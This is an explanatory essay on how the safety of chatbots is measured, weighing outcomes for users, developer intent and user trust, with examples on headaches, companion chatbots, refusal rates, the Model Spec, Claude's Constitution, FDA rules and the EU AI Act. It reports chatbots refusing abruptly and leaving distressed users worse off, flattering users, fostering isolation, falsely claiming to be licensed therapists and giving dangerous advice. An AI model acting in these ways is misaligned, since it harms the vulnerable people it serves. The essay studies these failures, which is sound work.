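# Measuring the safety of conversational AI: outcomes, developer intent and user trust

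## What it means to have evidence that a chatbot is safe

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most widely used chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce a fitting continuation of whatever a person types. General assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions on nearly any subject. Companion chatbots act as a friend or partner, and other products offer help with physical or mental health. People do not always use the product designed for their purpose. RISE Health's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites OpenAI's own count that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions.

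People offer mainly three kinds of evidence that a chatbot is safe. Some look at outcomes, and consider a chatbot safe if its users fare no worse than they would have without it. Others look at developer intent, and consider it safe if its developer means it to serve users well and has written its rules, trained it and described it accordingly. Others look at trust, and consider it safe if users who know it from experience expect it to serve them well in situations where it could fail them. Most people in the field combine these views, but disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

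### From the developer's aims to what happens to the user

Suppose a person gets a sudden, very severe headache and asks a general assistant what to do. In *Subarachnoid haemorrhage*, Britain's National Health Service advises anyone with a sudden, extremely painful headache that does not go away to call 999, the emergency number, because the cause may be bleeding on the brain. Five steps separate the developer's plans from what happens to this person.

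1. The developer has aims. It may have written a rule that the assistant should send people with warning signs to emergency care, and trained the model to follow it.
2. The model produces an answer. Training makes the intended answer more likely but does not guarantee it: in a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, two users who described such a headache in very similar words got opposite advice.
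3. The user trusts the answer, or does not.
4. The user acts: calls an ambulance, goes to bed, rings a sister.
5. Something happens. The headache passes, or surgeons treat a bleed in time, or they do not.

Evidence of developer intent comes from the first step, evidence of trust from the third and evidence of outcomes from the last. None of these directly measures the chatbot's answer or what the user did with it. Researchers can study the answer by testing the model without a user, and the user's action by observing what people do after a conversation. Whichever step they measure, they have to infer the others. For example, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that tests of the model can give early warning of harm, but that whether harm follows depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

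Here are five ways in which the evening could go, with the mark that each measure would give.

| What happens | Developer intent | Trust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is to lie down in a dark room. The user believes it. The cause is a migraine, which passes. | Good | High | Good |
| The answer is to lie down in a dark room. The user believes it. The cause is a bleed, and the user suffers lasting brain damage. | Good | High | Bad |
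| The answer is to call an ambulance. The user thinks this overcautious and stays at home with a bleed. | Good | Low | Bad |
| The answer is to call an ambulance. The user does so, and dies of the bleed in spite of treatment. | Good | High | Bad |
| The developer cared only about keeping people in conversation. The answer is still to call an ambulance, and the user does so and recovers. | Poor | High | Good |

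In the migraine case, all three measures come out well even though the advice was dangerous. The user who followed bad advice and the user who died despite good advice also score the same. Even taken together, then, the three measures do not distinguish a bad answer from a good one in a single conversation.

### Hazard, harm and the counterfactual

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether an event occurs that can cause harm, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. In the headache example, exposure depends on how many people with such a pain consult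 the assistant and how often its answer is wrong. The dangerous event is a bleed in someone who has just read that rest is enough. Harm could still be avoided if, for example, the person's husband calls an ambulance anyway.

The wrong answer is therefore a hazard, but it injures nobody by itself. The risk-management standard for medical devices lists incorrect information as an example of a hazard. According to the Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, this often causes confusion because information cannot harm anyone directly. Somebody has to act on it, or fail to act because of it. The distinction between hazard and harm also helps in interpreting public warnings. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. RISE Health reports that its main reasons were rapid adoption, a lack of regulatory oversight and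 mounting evidence that chatbots can generate unsafe medical guidance. Those are good reasons to expect harm, but they do not show how many people have been harmed.

Medical figures show how wide the gap between hazard and harm can be. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, notes that most people with a "thunderclap" headache, which typically peaks within one to five minutes, have no bleed, but it still wants doctors to send every suspected case to an emergency department immediately. Sjulstad, Brekke and colleagues, in *Sudden severe headache in the emergency department*, reviewed the records of 588 patients admitted to a Norwegian hospital with a sudden severe headache and found a bleed in 9.9% of them. Marcolini and Hine (2019), in *Approach to the Diagnosis and Management of Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, put the one-year death rate for such bleeds at up to 65% without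 treatment and 18% with proper diagnosis and treatment.

Suppose that a hundred people like the Norwegian patients ask an assistant, are told to lie down, and never go to hospital. About ten have a bleed. At the upper figure, six or seven of those ten die within a year. About two would have died even with treatment, so the bad answer has caused four or five deaths. The other ninety or so had no bleed, and most of them have no reason to remember the advice as bad. This estimate is rough, and probably too high for people asking from home, since patients admitted to hospital are more likely to have something seriously wrong. Still, anyone who checked on a handful of these users would probably conclude that the advice was fine.

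The calculation also depends on a comparison. It attributes to the chatbot only the deaths that would not have occurred without it, and it assumes that all hundred people would otherwise have gone to hospital. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. If half of the hundred would have gone to bed anyway, the answer changed nothing for them, and the number of deaths attributable to the chatbot falls by half. Good answers need the same comparison, because a chatbot that tells someone to go to hospital has saved nobody if that person was already going. Researchers cannot observe a counterfactual directly, so they have to estimate it, usually from a comparable group of people who did not use the chatbot.

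The headache is an easy case in some respects, because there is a right answer and the injury is physical and comes quickly. With a companion chatbot, the worry may be that someone withdraws from friends over months, and then it is hard to say which message was the hazard. The Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* summarises a workshop whose participants wanted to separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them and from the social and developmental setting of the user's life.

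ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society. A chatbot can therefore be safe without being free of all hazards. Measurement can show how large the risk is, but someone still has to decide how many wrong answers about headaches are acceptable in exchange for the people the chatbot sends to hospital in time.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

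*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vulnerability is essential to this definition. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache may have their life at stake, while someone who asks for a limerick risks little.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) distinguishes trust, a subjective attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, which consists of objective characteristics of the chatbot. A chatbot is trustworthy to the extent that it is reliable and serves the user's interests, whatever the user believes. Users can trust a chatbot too much or too little, and their trust is calibrated when it matches the chatbot's trustworthiness. Lee and See give examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal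 Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

Users can also trust different things about a chatbot. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust that an assistant has the skill to do its job from trust that the assistant, or the company behind it, has the right motives. A person might think an assistant knows a lot about medicine but suspect that its maker wants to sell something. A single survey question about "trust" wouldn't distinguish between these judgments.

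Reliance means acting on the advice. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because time, effort and circumstances intervene. The person with the headache may fully believe that they should call an ambulance and still stay at home because two children are asleep upstairs. Another person may have little trust in the assistant but call 999 out of caution. A researcher who inferred their actions from a survey of trust would be wrong about both.

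### Proxy measures, validity and Goodhart's law

Deaths from bad advice are rare, slow to come to light and hard to attribute, so people who assess chatbots mostly rely on proxy measures, which stand in for the quantity that matters because they are easier to obtain. A common example is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* against confusing such figures with real-world results. Halving a model's score for toxic language, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm that language causes.

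They suggest a correction that brings the proxy one step nearer to its target. Multiply the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests on each of two subjects can still give far more harmful answers on one than on the other. If harmful requests on the first subject make up one in a hundred of all requests, and those on the second make up one in ten thousand, the model gives 500 harmful answers per million requests on the first and 5 per million on the second. Even these adjusted figures count only answers, and someone still has to read an answer and act on it before anyone is harmed.

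A measure is valid if it captures what it claims to capture. The idea comes from psychology, which has to measure things that nobody can see, such as personality traits; *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces it to a paper that Cronbach and Meehl published in 1955. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists several things to check, including whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether its scores correlate with some outside sign of what it is meant to measure. For example, a multiple-choice test on the causes of headache covers medical knowledge but not the work of getting a frightened person to mention that the pain came on within a minute. Without that detail, the knowledge may be of no use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can return the same score every time and still miss part of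 its target.

All three kinds of evidence may reflect something other than safety. A user's rating of trust may mostly reflect a pleasant tone. A developer's published rules may reflect its lawyers' advice. Even a count of deaths is a proxy if it comes from newspapers, because it depends partly on which deaths reporters heard about.

A measure can also lose its validity over time. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Suppose that a developer trains its model to raise the share of headache questions that get the answer "call an ambulance". The model can reach a perfect score by giving that answer to everyone with a headache, including people with hangovers,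 and users will learn to ignore it. The score would then be almost useless as a measure of good judgement, even if it was informative before. A company that sets its staff a target for user trust runs a similar risk, because giving the chatbot a warmer manner may raise trust without improving its answers.

According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), scores on AI tests influence pre-release evaluations, guidelines for buyers and the documents developers publish about their models, but researchers rarely audit what the scores measure.

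### Deciding on release, monitoring and assigning blame

People also want evidence of safety for different purposes, and arguments about chatbots often run these together.

Before a chatbot is released, a developer or regulator must use the available evidence to forecast how much harm it will do across everyone who might use it. Almost nobody has used it yet, so there are no figures on its outcomes in ordinary life. The decision therefore rests on tests of the model, trials with volunteers, experience with similar products and the developer's intentions. Weidinger and colleagues describe evaluation in these terms, as a basis for responsible decisions about developing and deploying a system. In the headache example, the useful facts would be how often the answer is wrong and how many people are likely to ask.

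After release, the task is to monitor real use for problems that the tests missed and to check whether updates have made them worse. This requires counts of events, a rough estimate of how many people use the product, and some estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Certainty about any single case matters less. If more people with brain bleeds began to arrive at hospital late after consulting an assistant, that would justify changing the product well before anyone could prove that it had caused a particular death.

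To assign blame, a court or an inquiry asks whether the chatbot's answer contributed to a particular user's death, what the developer knew at the time and what it should have foreseen. Developer intent carries most weight here, but a developer has to consider more than its product's stated purpose. ISO/IEC ask standards writers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, meaning use the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. A person in pain asking a general assistant a medical question is an obvious candidate.

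Evidence that suits one of these purposes can mislead when used for another. A lack of proof that a chatbot killed anyone may be a sound defence in a lawsuit, but it is weak evidence that the product does no harm, because harm is so hard to prove in single cases. A low rate of injury across millions of users can justify a release, but it does not answer the complaint of a family whose relative followed a dangerous instruction. A court might also reasonably find that a company took every sensible precaution, even if the hospital figures gave the company good reason to change how its assistant answers questions about headaches.

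## Judging safety by what happens to users

The case for judging a chatbot by outcomes starts from the definition of safety. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a product is safe if it carries no intolerable risk of harm. Harm happens to people, who may lose sleep, fall out with friends or die, so evidence about people should outweigh evidence about text when the two disagree. On this view, a chatbot is unsafe if its users do worse than they would have without it, even if examiners pass all its answers. If examiners mark its answers as dangerous but its users come to no more harm than they would have without it, the examiners overestimated the danger.

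The argument against relying on transcripts also assumes that text does not reliably predict harm, and some people who build tests of text agree. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test made from the real conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, warns that a strong score is not evidence of clinical safety. Asking users whether they liked the chatbot is not a reliable way to measure its effects either. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* points out that a person can greatly enjoy talking to a therapy bot while their symptoms stay the same, and that a clumsy bot can still give someone useful information.

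### Harm without an unsafe answer

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) make the psychiatric version of this case in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health*. They report that many clinicians now see a minority of users drift, over days or weeks, towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. In some of the cases they recount, the chatbot allegedly wrote plainly dangerous messages, as with a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. But they argue that a person can also deteriorate without any overtly unsafe message. Someone might talk to a companion chatbot until three every morning, stop answering friends' calls and think about little else. A test that grades the chatbot's last message would not detect this. Morrin and colleagues compare relying on such a test to running an alcohol programme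 that helps only people who are visibly jaundiced.

They want evaluators to follow the whole dialogue instead, much as examiners watch a trainee doctor through a full interview with an actor. But even a complete transcript doesn't show the user's mental state. Two people might both write that they have found a hidden pattern in the news, when one is amused by the idea and would drop it if a friend laughed, and the other has not slept for two nights and cannot consider that it might be false. Morrin and colleagues say that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, and that psychiatrists have the same difficulty in person. Their highest-risk patients sometimes say the least, while someone who seems out of touch with reality when they talk may be no danger to anyone.

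So they propose following the person as well, and suggest these outcomes:

| When | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Straight after a conversation | How certain the person feels, whether they would consider counterevidence, how agitated they are, how strongly they want to continue |
| That night and afterwards | Sleep, and behaviour in ordinary life |
| When someone needs help | Whether the system escalated properly, and whether the person engaged with support |
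| Over the longer term, from health records | Hospital admissions, use of mental-health legislation, changes in medication, self-harm |

To collect data on the long-term outcomes, clinicians would report suspected episodes and patients could agree to donate their transcripts, which researchers would ideally link to health records. Morrin and colleagues also suggest supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy or ways of ending a conversation.

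The article makes an argument and contains no new data. Its cases make the drift plausible, but they do not show how common it is or how often the chatbot causes it. Poor sleep and withdrawal from friends can also be early signs of an illness that would have developed anyway, which is one reason to track people over time and against a comparison group. Morrin and colleagues also want to keep checks on single answers for acute hazards, but they object that such checks have become nearly the whole of safety evaluation.

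### Better off or worse off

People who work with children in difficulty judge chatbot answers in a similar way. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners in the United States, including social workers, educators, therapists and psychologists. Each saw two or three invented messages from a child, with two real chatbot answers to each message, and said whether the child would end up better off, worse off or much the same. Many existing tests of child safety instead check whether an answer contains prohibited material. Cha and colleagues say these tests measure "surface-level safety", which they contrast with "practical safety", which depends on whether the answer is likely to improve or worsen the child's situation.

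In one message, a 14-year-old asks what to buy a boyfriend who is turning 33. An answer that helped with the gift but missed the danger alarmed practitioners, even though a list of gifts contains nothing prohibited. They also thought accurate information could do harm through its wording. One said a child who does not see the relationship as violent would never call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name. The same practitioner expected that telling children school staff must report abuse, though true, would frighten many of them out of asking for help.

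However, the practitioners were predicting outcomes. Nobody followed a real child, and each answer came from a single exchange, without the history a regular user would have. The practitioners also disagreed with each other. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one thought the advice could be very dangerous in the circumstances and another endorsed it. The study can't show which of them was right, but it is good evidence that experts care about what happens to the child, and that a test for prohibited content misses things they consider harmful.

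Settling such disagreements would take agreed measures as well as more data. Two teams could follow the same users and reach different verdicts because one counted lost sleep as a harm and the other only hospital admissions. Participants in the Stanford Center for Digital Health workshop discussed how to define and categorise harms from chatbots, how to measure them in real-world settings, and how measurement could help reduce them. They called for clearer categories of harm, more standardised measurement and more coordination between companies, researchers and regulators.

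### Why refusals can harm and benefits count

The difference between judging text and judging outcomes is clearest with refusals. Many tests count a refusal as a success, which makes sense if refusing leaves the user's situation unchanged. Several of the practitioners thought a refusal could leave a child worse off. If a child who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on finally asks for help and gets a refusal, they may conclude that asking is pointless.

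Adults describe something similar. A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said that a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". One user in the same study was wary of 988, the American crisis line, because it had checked their location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. A referral to 988 may not help that person. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm a sudden refusal can do to someone in distress. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, a systematic review, describes models that broke off conversations about suicide without explanation and left users feeling abandoned or disoriented.

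This is mostly testimony about how refusals feel. Morrin and colleagues add evidence by analogy: patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. They concede that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. The clinicians in *Beyond the Single Turn* still thought that the risks of crisis support from a language model outweighed the harm of a referral that feels like abandonment. They may be right, but they weighed the possible harms of both options, and a test that scores every refusal as safe leaves that comparison out.

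Evaluators have to count benefits for the same reason. If they recorded only the harms caused by answers, they would rank a chatbot that refuses everything as the safest available, even though it never persuades anyone to see a doctor. One of the child-safety practitioners said she would rather a young person had something to support them in the moment than nothing at all.

### The effect of a chatbot

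The effect of a chatbot on a person is the difference between what happens to them with it and what would have happened without it:

effect = outcome with the chatbot − outcome without the chatbot

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies this definition to any possible change to a product or policy. If a good outcome scores 1 and a bad one 0, the effect on each person is +1 (the change helped), 0 (it made no difference) or −1 (it harmed them). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so individual effects stay unknown, but researchers can estimate the average effect by randomly assigning people to use the chatbot or not and comparing the two groups.

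Whether a chatbot helped or harmed a user depends on what the user would have done without it. For someone in distress at three in the morning, the alternative might be a patient friend, a crisis line, a search engine or nothing. The same conversation could leave them worse off than talking to the friend would have, but better off than having no help at all. One practitioner hesitated to condemn a chatbot's answer to a child because the child could easily have found the information on Google.

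Taking a chatbot away from someone is also different from never having given it to them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* discusses the grief people may feel when they suddenly lose an AI system they relied on for support. If researchers took a companion chatbot away from regular users for a week and those users felt worse, the chatbot might look beneficial even though the study had only shown the harm of losing it.

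### When the average improves and crises rise

Suppose 1,000,000 people use a companion chatbot for a year. It makes 300,000 of them feel slightly better, averts 200 mental-health crises, causes 500, and makes no difference to anyone else. If a slight improvement counts as 1 point of wellbeing and a crisis as a loss of 100 points, the benefits come to 300,000 + 20,000 = 320,000 points and the harms to 50,000. The average user gains 0.27 points, even though the chatbot has led to a net increase of 300 crises. The average would fall only if a crisis counted more than 1,000 times as much as a slight improvement.

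Counting crises separately helps, but it shows only the net change, not how many crises the chatbot caused or averted. Suppose that 5,000 of these people would have had a crisis without the chatbot, and 5,300 have one with it. Even a perfect trial would show only those two totals, which would be the same whether the chatbot had caused 300 crises and averted none or caused all 5,300 and averted all 5,000. Kallus proves that, except in special cases, data like these can only put bounds on the number of people harmed, in this case between 300 and 5,300.

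Knowing more about the users beforehand narrows the range for how many crises the chatbot could have caused. If crises rose by 450 among people with a history of psychosis and fell by 150 among everyone else, the chatbot must have caused at least 450.

A net increase of 300 crises could mean 300 caused and none averted, or 500 caused and 200 averted, and the difference might matter. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain why in *Counterfactual harm*, using the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived. With the second, one patient in ten dies who would have survived without it.

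Their proposal is to give harm extra weight:

value = benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

Here λ (lambda) stands for how averse the decision-maker is to causing harm. When λ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary average. In the companion example, the result favors the chatbot until a point of harm counts 6.4 times as much as a point of benefit. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose λ.

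Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to a simpler rule, which compares treatments in pairs and switches whenever the new one leaves at least as many people better off as worse off. They use an invented example about tuberculosis to show that this rule can lead back to the treatment it started from. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. Similarly, a chatbot developer that compared each update only with the previous version could end up with a product that was worse for most users than the original.

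Sawant and Stensrud would instead score each outcome by how good it is and compare the averages, which always gives a consistent ranking. Richens and colleagues also avoid circular rankings if they compare every option with the same default. But a plain average hid the extra crises in the companion example, so Sawant and Stensrud's method protects people in crisis only if the scale gives a crisis enough weight.

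Whether gains to many people can make up for grave harm to a few is a moral question on which people who judge safety by outcomes disagree. Doctors accept such trades, since most useful drugs harm some patients. But a patient who takes a drug usually stands to benefit from it and has been told the risks. The 500 people in the example may have had no prospect of benefit and no warning, and each of the 300,000 would lose very little if the chatbot were withdrawn. Withdrawing it would, however, harm the 200 people whose crises it would have averted.

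In practice, a developer can usually change a chatbot instead of keeping it as it is or withdrawing it. Suppose the developer could prevent 400 of the 500 crises by changing how the chatbot responds to agitated users, without losing any of the benefits. The chatbot would then avert more crises than it caused. The small gains to the 300,000 users would not justify leaving it unchanged, because those users would get the same gains from the changed version.

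### Late evidence and lucky developers

Critics of this position object that studying outcomes can reveal a dangerous chatbot only after it has hurt its first users, and that the developer might have replaced the model by the time a study was finished. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* notes that general-purpose models change so fast that findings about their safety quickly go out of date, and that many tools built specifically for mental health lack validated outcomes.

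Defenders can reply that a developer need not release a chatbot to a million people at once. At the rates in the example, a first release to 10,000 people would cause about five crises instead of 500. The developer could also measure more immediate outcomes, such as certainty, the urge to continue and that night's sleep, and stop the release if they got worse.

This reply is partly right. A staged release limits the damage, but the chatbot would avert about two crises as well as causing some, so the total would rise only from about 50 to 53, which would be hard to notice. A short first stage would also miss harm that takes months to build. Nobody yet knows how well a bad night's sleep predicts a later crisis, which is why Morrin and colleagues want to link conversations to health records. Before release, then, even someone who puts outcomes first has to rely largely on tests of the model.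 This is consistent with putting outcomes first as long as they give evidence about people priority over those tests when it arrives.

The other objection is that a careless developer may be lucky. Suppose a company releases the same companion chatbot without ever checking how it answers suicidal users, and 1,000 people sign up. At a rate of 500 crises per million users, there is about a 60% chance that the chatbot causes none. It would seem absurd to call the chatbot safe on the strength of that record.

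Judging safety by outcomes means judging it by what is likely to happen to everyone who might use the product, not just by what has happened so far, and 1,000 users reveal little about that. The company's carelessness is also a reason to expect worse outcomes. If the chatbot went on to serve a hundred million people and they fared no worse than they would have without it, a defender of this view would call it safe, even if the company deserved little credit. That verdict would apply only to the version those people had used. If the company then changed the model, much of the evidence about the new version's safety would come from what the company was trying to do and how carefully it had checked, until outcomes for that version were known.

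## Judging safety by what the developer intends

People who judge a chatbot's safety by developer intent start from evidence that exists before a new version has any outcomes: the rules the developer wrote for the model, what it chose to reward in training, how it decided to describe the product and what it learned from the previous version.

"Developer intent" can mean at least four things, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a user might tell a general assistant that they feel well again and plan to stop taking the tablets their psychiatrist prescribed.

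| Sense of intent | What it might be in this case | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The assistant should be candid about medical risks and should not flatter | Documents on the developer's website |
| Training objective | Training rewarded answers that users liked, and users like agreement | Reward signals, which developers seldom disclose in detail |
| Claimed use | The assistant is for general use and does not replace a doctor | Advertising, labels, terms of use |
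| Knowledge | Staff had seen an earlier version encourage people to stop their medication | Internal tests, complaints and emails, which often surface only in lawsuits |

This developer's rules and advertising are respectable, but its training works against the rules and its staff have been warned. Whether a reader concludes that the company "meant well" therefore depends on which documents they read.

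### What developers publish about wellbeing and engagement

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults in the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Hard rules are mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophe, physical harm or lawbreaking, and no user can override them. Defaults apply until a user, or a business building on the model, asks for something else. They include truthfulness and the guidance against sycophancy, though a user can set truthfulness aside only with an explicit instruction.

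OpenAI says it intends to optimise the model's answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves OpenAI much discretion. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for two hours every night because they are lonely may be getting comfort, or may be avoiding everyone else they know, and OpenAI has to decide which of those hours are beneficial. OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it revised the Model Spec to instruct the model to support users' ties with other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself. It has also added break reminders to long sessions.

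Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a longer and more discursive document, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate request. Anthropic does not want Claude to be sycophantic, or to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's interest. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while encouraging them to have other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because they are better off for it, as they would return to a good friend.

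The two companies also differ in method. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority so that the model can settle conflicts between them. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, partly because it believes narrow training can have broad effects. It fears that if it taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, Claude would learn to care more about covering itself than about the user. Anthropic describes this as its present understanding and gives no experiment in support. The concern is consistent with the view of some of the practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues that refusals could leave a child worse off.

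Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models may not behave as the documents describe. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. Publishing the documents still provides a standard for judging that behaviour. Anthropic argues that publication lets people tell which behaviours it intended, and OpenAI similarly argues that it helps people tell a bug from a feature.

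Both documents reflect the company's interests as well as the user's. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's objectives include preventing serious harm and keeping its "license to operate", and these can conflict. Anthropic describes commercial success as central to its mission. This isn't sinister, but readers can't tell from the rules what either company would do if a safer model meant losing a tenth of its customers.

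### The case for examining intent

An outsider can read a developer's rules, and a regulator with the right powers can demand its training plans, before anyone has used the product. If the plan is to reward a companion chatbot for every extra minute that users stay, the problem is clear without a year of data on users' sleep.

The developer also controls its own intent. It decides what to reward, whom to advertise to and whether to act on complaints. How users fare depends partly on things it cannot control, such as whether they have a patient friend or can get an appointment with a psychiatrist. A developer that learns only that its users are sleeping badly still has to work out which of its decisions to change.

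OpenAI concedes that real use includes many rare cases that appear only at scale. When no test has covered a case, what a model does depends on what it has learned more generally. Suppose a user with diabetes asks for help planning a long religious fast, and none of the developer's tests mentions fasting. A model that has learned to look after people's health will probably raise the danger to their blood sugar, while one that has learned to please may write an encouraging timetable with no warning. Knowing what the developer trained for would help to predict which answer the user gets, perhaps more than a high mark on five hundred unrelated questions would. This is a reason to look at the training objective, but a much weaker reason to read the published rules.

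Finally, intent separates negligence from bad luck. Suppose two companies each have a million users, and one user of each dies after following a bad answer. The first company had tested similar questions with doctors and found no fault, and it corrected the answer the day it heard of the death. The second had received three reports of the bad answer and done nothing, because a correction would have delayed a launch. Their outcome figures are identical, but most people would blame only the second company. They would also expect it to have more deaths the following year, so the difference between the companies matters even to someone who cares only about future users.

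Judging intent depends on access to evidence, and the most informative evidence is the hardest for outsiders to see. They can read a company's rules and advertisements, which are also the easiest things for it to improve, but they rarely see reward signals or internal warnings. Teams within a company may also have different intentions. Its safety staff may sincerely want shorter conversations while its growth staff have a target for longer ones, and the published rules may have come from only one of those teams.

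### Intended use and the FDA

Medical-device law shows how regulators can judge intent from observable evidence. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, subject to some exemptions. Federal regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Officials can infer this intent from advertisements, statements by the company's representatives and the product's design. If a company advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression, the Food and Drug Administration can require evidence before the chatbot goes on sale, but the company may not have to submit any if it advertises the same chatbot as a friendly listener.

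This distinction limited the scope of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee meeting on 6 November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said at the start that the meeting would deal with devices intended for mental-health conditions and would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. At that time the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Large numbers of people were already discussing their mental health with general assistants, which were outside the meeting's scope.

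The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. The agency then changed the claims one at a time, asking about a version sold without a prescription, one that also diagnosed depression in people who had never seen a doctor about it, and one that treated several conditions related to sadness. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records growing caution. Committee members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They discussed whether trials should show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement, and they wanted a way to confirm that a user really had a diagnosis. Much of the software could have stayed the same across these versions, but the claims determined who would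 use it and with how much supervision, and so how much evidence the committee wanted.

A regulator has good reasons to begin with a developer's claims. It can check them before the product is sold and use them to decide which trial to ask for. Without some such limit, the FDA might have to review diaries, search engines and self-help books, since people use all of these to manage their moods. But the rule also gives companies a reason to claim little. A company that says its product treats depression has to run trials, but it may avoid them by not making that claim, even if people use the product for that purpose.

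Several speakers at the meeting thought this was already happening. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area in which companies market products for other purposes but people use them as mental-health tools. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, called the distinction between wellness products and devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, defended the distinction, arguing that well-designed wellness products carry low risk. He said his company repeatedly tells users that Ash cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. His defense depends on such notices changing how people use the product, which a statement of intended use cannot establish.

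The committee warned against letting a device's function drift from its intended use after approval. A chatbot's function can drift without any decision by its maker, since users can raise any subject. Two other speakers, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, said that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A developer might therefore disclaim medical use in its terms while its chatbot claims to be a therapist.

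In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on general wellness products. It does not intend to examine these as devices if they carry low risk and their makers claim only to support a healthy lifestyle. Intended use therefore still determines whether the FDA examines a low-risk wellness product as a device. The same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space for medical questions. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI stresses the tool is no substitute for professional care, and that the company says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI knows about this use, but whether it *intends* the use in the FDA's sense depends largely on what it claims the product does for those people.

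### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a similar idea. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, promotional statements and technical documentation. The Act uses this concept to classify systems as high-risk and to set their providers' obligations. Like the ISO/IEC guide, it also requires those providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

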